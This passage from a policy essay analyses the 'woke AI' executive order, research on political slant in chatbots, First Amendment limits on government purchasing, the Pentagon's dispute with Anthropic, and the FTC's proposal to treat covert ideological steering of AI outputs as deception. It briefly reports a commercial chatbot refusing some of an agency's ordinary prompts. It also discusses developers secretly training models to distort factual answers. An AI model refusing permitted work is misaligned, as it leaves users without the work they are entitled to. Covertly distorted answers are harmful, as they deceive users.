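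None of this shows that the bias comes from the expert class, as Lukianoff believes. Rozado's results come closest to addressing the cause. Base models, which are trained on raw web text but not yet trained to be assistants, leaned left only mildly. The finished chatbots leaned further, which suggests that much of the slant enters when companies refine a model with examples and feedback. Rozado cautions that base models often write incoherently, so his results may understate their lean. His comparison also can't show whether anyone intended the slant, and the order's neutrality principle depends on intent.

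Some evidence also supports Lukianoff's claim about refusals. A study by Meta's Oversight Board found that Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one criticizing Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, according to AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). But those refusals look more like deference to governments that restrict speech than like the taboos of American experts.

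### Can competition correct a slant that most models share?

These results are a problem for Lukianoff's remedy. AI companies were already competing hard in June 2026, and most of their models still leaned left. Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers gave only a left-leaning position. Hall told the Post he was surprised that other companies hadn't caught up with Gemini. Comparing models also reveals only where they differ. If they all make the same mistake, a user who checks one against another will become more confident in that mistake.

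In *Lukianoff's Blind Spot*, Gibb makes a related criticism of Lukianoff's broader plans for testing academic research. Gibb argues that Lukianoff never tests his own founding assumption that open and adversarial inquiry corrects itself.

In his testimony and his essays with Thierer, Lukianoff doesn't address the problem of a shared slant beyond saying that truth is more likely to emerge from contestation than from prior restraint. His argument allows the following reply, though he hasn't made it himself.

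Lukianoff could argue that the slant isn't permanent. Rozado notes that further training on politically skewed text can move a model to almost any point on the political spectrum, and he thinks cheaper open models could bring more variety. Google's models already seemed close to neutral to Stanford's raters in May 2025, two months before Trump signed the order, so at least one large company came close to neutrality without it. And if people trust neutral answers more, companies have a commercial reason to provide them.

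That reason is stronger when customers can see the difference. RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) praises an AI developer for publishing a test of 1,350 paired prompts, with each pair asking the same question from opposing political sides. The developer's own model did well, as one might expect, but rivals can rerun the test or write a harder one. Mattox and Krosse, in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry of Truth*, suggest ranking AI models regularly, as FIRE ranks colleges on free speech. They note that the top college score rose from 64% in 2020 to nearly 80% in 2026. But a higher top score doesn't show that the typical campus improved, and the problem here is bias in the typical chatbot.

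Competition could also lead companies to sell a left-wing model to the left and a right-wing model to the right. Hall worries that people would then hear only what they already believe.

Lukianoff's best reply holds even if competition works poorly. Users can switch to another chatbot if Google misjudges what balance means, but if the government misjudges it, every vendor that wants federal contracts has a reason to copy the mistake, and the differences between chatbots that might have exposed it begin to disappear. This is a good argument against a single official standard, but it doesn't reduce the existing slant. An agency that needs a chatbot now still needs some way to judge the models on sale.

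## Does the objection hold when the government is only a customer?

Defenders of the order argue that every buyer sets terms, and that an agency can hardly pick a chatbot for its staff without deciding what a good answer looks like. In their view, Trump is deciding what the government will pay for, not controlling what Americans hear from AI, and companies can still sell whatever they like to everyone else.

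City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, published a defense of this kind by a writer who had helped David Sacks define "woke AI". The writer argues that developers can't avoid choosing values for their models. Anthropic, for example, has a "constitution" that lists the principles it wants Claude to follow. If every model carries somebody's values, the government may as well choose the ones it pays for. That is a reasonable argument for letting a buyer choose, but it weakens the case for calling the result neutral. If no model is free of values, "neutral" has to mean values that officials accept, which is close to what worries Lukianoff.

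Other defenders liked the order mainly because it was milder than they had feared. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the right-leaning Abundance Institute, told Oremus (2025), in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, that his earlier concerns were "overblown" and that companies could easily comply. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, disliked the "woke AI" label but called the text "pretty reasonable" because it allows for technical limits and lets companies comply by disclosing a model's instructions. He said it would set a "bad precedent" if enforcement turned into ideological pressure. Both men spoke within days of the signing, before any agency had written contract terms. Arnold's reasoning is harder to apply to the Energy Department's clause, which leaves out the exception for disclosed judgments.

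R Street shares Lukianoff's worry but thinks the order is unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment or change the course of the market, because it doesn't directly regulate how companies build or use LLMs. Yet in the same analysis, R Street warns of "a dangerous precedent" and says the government appears to be "forcing an ideological shift onto the industry". It's hard to see how the order could do that without changing the market. The legal defense of the order is strongest if its effects stay inside the government, so it matters which prediction is right.

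### What a buyer may demand

The legal defense begins with the government speech doctrine, which lets the government take sides when it speaks for itself. A health department can campaign against smoking without giving tobacco companies equal time. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explained on the podcast *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025) that because the government may hold a view, it may also buy things that suit that view and pay some people to speak and not others.

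His main precedent is *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government could forbid family planning clinics to counsel patients about abortion in federally funded programs. The clinics could still offer that counseling in separate programs paid for with other money.

This rule fits well when a chatbot answers the public's questions for an agency, since the answers are the agency's own. It also fits well when a chatbot helps an employee draft a memo. It fits less well when the government pays for a tool that other people use to make their own arguments. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a restriction that stopped federally funded legal aid lawyers from challenging welfare laws, because those lawyers spoke for their clients and not for the government.

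Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally can't require a company to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a federal contract, even though nobody has a right to such a contract. Otherwise officials could use contracts to suppress speech that they have no power to ban. In 1996 the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a trash hauler who had criticized a Kansas county board, and held that the First Amendment can protect contractors who lose existing work in retaliation for their speech. The Court left open whether bidders for new contracts have the same protection, which matters here because Trump's order works mostly through new contracts.

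The most useful case for judging the order is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, from 2013. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on the condition that each group adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. (Rozenshtein misremembered it on the podcast as a duty to promote abstinence, which doesn't affect his argument.)

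Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished terms that define what a program pays for from terms that use the program's money to control speech outside it. The government could refuse to fund the promotion of prostitution, but it could not make a group profess the government's belief as its own, because a group can't hold a belief only while it spends federal money. Roberts admitted that the line isn't always clear. Officials can describe almost any demand as part of the program, so a court has to look at the demand's actual effect.

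The order's vague terms, the other common complaint about it, are also easier to defend when the government is paying. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld a law requiring a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. A criminal law that vague would probably fail. But the Court said it would face a different case if officials used the standard to penalize viewpoints they disliked. A company could raise Lukianoff's concern about what the principles mean "in practice" on that basis, but it would need evidence of how officials had treated it.

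### One model for agencies and another for the public

If a company gives agencies a version of its chatbot that meets the neutrality terms and leaves its public version unchanged, the terms define the product the government is buying, as in *Rust*. The company remains free to express any view through its other products, such as, in Rozenshtein's example, a "WokeGPT" sold to anyone who wants it. He considered the order "pretty clearly" on the lawful side of the line. His written analysis, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, concludes that the order is "likely constitutional".

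Separate versions are practical for at least some developers. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's dedicated set of models for national security customers.

The answer would change if an agency refused the federal version because it disliked WokeGPT. The government would then be using a contract to control speech it wasn't paying for, which is much closer to the condition the Court rejected in 2013. Rozenshtein recalled that before Trump released the order, some people had expected it to work this way, and said that would have been "a huge deal".

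### One model for everybody

Many agencies buy the same product as everyone else. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, illustrates how changes to a shared model would reach the public with the example of a college student who asks ChatGPT about climate change and gets much the same answer as an Environmental Protection Agency employee.

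Even so, a company would have trouble winning on this ground. The contract term covers only what the agency buys, and it affects the company's other customers only because the company chooses to keep one model. In *Rust*, the Court accepted a similar burden when it allowed a rule that made clinics separate their activities at their own expense. Unlike the 2013 condition, the order also doesn't make a company profess a belief, so a company can sell a neutral chatbot to the government and an opinionated one to the public without contradicting itself.

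The company's best reply would be that a second system prompt is cheap but a second round of training may not be, so a small developer might have to choose between changing its model for everyone and giving up federal work. Rozenshtein accepts that "huge spillover effects" on ordinary users could support a First Amendment argument. He doesn't expect them, because developers have limited control over what a model learns from most of the internet and can change or disclose a system prompt much more easily.

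That prediction leaves out the stage in between, fine-tuning, which is further training that shapes how a model behaves. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher on the same podcast, said this was where she had seen people raise First Amendment concerns. Rozado's comparison of base models with finished chatbots also suggests that much of the political slant enters after the initial training. Developers have more control during fine-tuning, and a company that retrains its model then may find it simplest to give everyone the retrained version.

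The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) bases its objection on this spillover. It concedes that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, but argues that the government may not use that power to influence what the public can get. It warns that lucrative contracts can lead companies to add features or biases that "often roll down to the user". EFF was writing when the order was new, and doesn't name a company that had changed its public chatbot to win federal work.

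The *City Journal* defense unintentionally supports EFF's argument. Its writer praises the order because federal contracting will "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence", and credits Trump with turning the technology away from "woke". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the order leaves public products alone. A company challenging the order would certainly quote the article, though it doesn't prove what Trump intended, since the writer was an outside adviser and Trump disclaimed any wish to regulate the private market.

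Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Oremus that the order isn't neutral, because it rules out certain left-leaning views and no right-leaning ones. He suspected that officials would treat any information about transgender care as "woke". Jain accepts that the government may set some standards for what it buys, as long as limits on speech relate to the purpose of the purchase. By that test, an agency could require a benefits chatbot to state the eligibility rules correctly, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban on mentioning unconscious bias. Jain's criticism of the word "neutral" is persuasive, but it's less secure as a legal argument, because the government doesn't have to be neutral when it speaks for itself.

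Courts may never settle this question. Rozenshtein thinks no large AI company will sue over the order, because the government is a customer these companies hope to sell a lot to.

Lukianoff's objection doesn't depend on a lawsuit, but it is stronger for some purchases than others. It is weak for a tool that only federal employees see, because somebody in the government has to decide whether the tool is good enough. It is stronger for a model that the public also uses. It barely applies to the order's disclosure provisions, since an official can read a system prompt without deciding what neutrality is. DiResta favors disclosure because she thinks every system has some built-in values and companies should show users what they are.

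### When the buyer punishes the seller

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic went well beyond a refusal to buy. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude and drop its last two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic refused. Trump then told every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth labeled it a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), FIRE and its allies called this retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On August 27 Lin agreed that it was unlawful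 retaliation, though she noted that the department was free to choose another vendor. Anthropic's side also conceded that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), in a separate challenge before the federal appeals court in Washington. That case concerned a second designation, and the government argued that Lin's ruling didn't help Anthropic there because the two designations were distinct actions, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, whereas Lin had found that the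 company had no backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The argument that the government is only a customer doesn't apply to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against private companies. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July 2026, would treat undisclosed ideological steering of AI outputs as deception. The policy would apply to chatbots that Trump's purchasing order doesn't cover.

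The proposal grew out of Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which Trump also set up the task force to challenge state AI laws. He gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement*, 2026). The FTC took more than six months. The proposal also cites "Preventing Woke AI" directly, according to EFF.

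According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask. Customers therefore expect the systems to try to answer truthfully. A company that secretly trains a model to pursue some other goal may mislead them, and Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. The FTC gives the example of a developer that makes its model distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by mistake, don't count as this kind of deception.

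A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but a sentence "buried in terms of service" may not be enough. Rozenshtein's WokeGPT would probably need a prominent label. Complying with a state law does not excuse a company, and the FTC argues that federal law may override laws like Colorado's if they push companies to distort outputs without disclosing it.

This is close to the theory in Bailey's letters about antisemitism, and it has the same weakness. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, but the FTC also relies on implied promises. Officials would have to decide what the undistorted answer was before they could show that a company broke an implied promise.

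The FTC received more than 300 comments on its proposal, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. EFF and two other groups told the agency that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth" and warned that vague terms would invite jawboning. They pointed out that the FTC concedes that the "exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". The ACLU also raised First Amendment concerns in its *AI Policy Statement* (2026) and called the proposal a "thinly veiled" attempt to override state AI laws.

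Some critics agree with much of the FTC's diagnosis. The Cato Institute agrees that state bills on AI discrimination threaten free speech, but rejects the FTC's remedy. TechFreedom thinks consumers deserve to know when a developer has given a model hidden objectives, but objects that the FTC assumes promises no company made and applies its rule to "one set of viewpoints but not another". Adam Thierer, who wrote the April 2026 essay with Lukianoff, and his R Street colleague Spence Purnell argued that the FTC would struggle to prove deception because most LLMs already carry disclosures.

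CyberScoop found some support for the charge of one-sidedness. Anthropic appears more than half a dozen times in the FTC proposal's footnotes, often as an example of ideological bias. Elon Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when Grok's answers upset him, but the FTC doesn't mention him or xAI. Grok appears only in a footnote citing an advertisement for it as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Lukianoff's warning about officials defining neutrality applies more to this selection of examples than to anything in the text of the purchasing order.

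America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the policy in full, arguing that a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect an AI system to take "overwhelmingly liberal positions". Tests do show that most chatbots lean left, but the FTC's theory applies only if a developer steered the model on purpose, and a left lean doesn't prove that.

FIRE doesn't appear to have commented on the proposal or signed a joint letter about it. Its argument against Bailey's letters would apply with little change, because the FTC would also be using consumer law to judge political answers.

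The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version as of early December 2026. A policy statement wouldn't bind courts, but companies often feel they have to follow one anyway. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote in a 2024 dissent that agencies go too far when they announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement", and TechFreedom quoted the dissent back to him.
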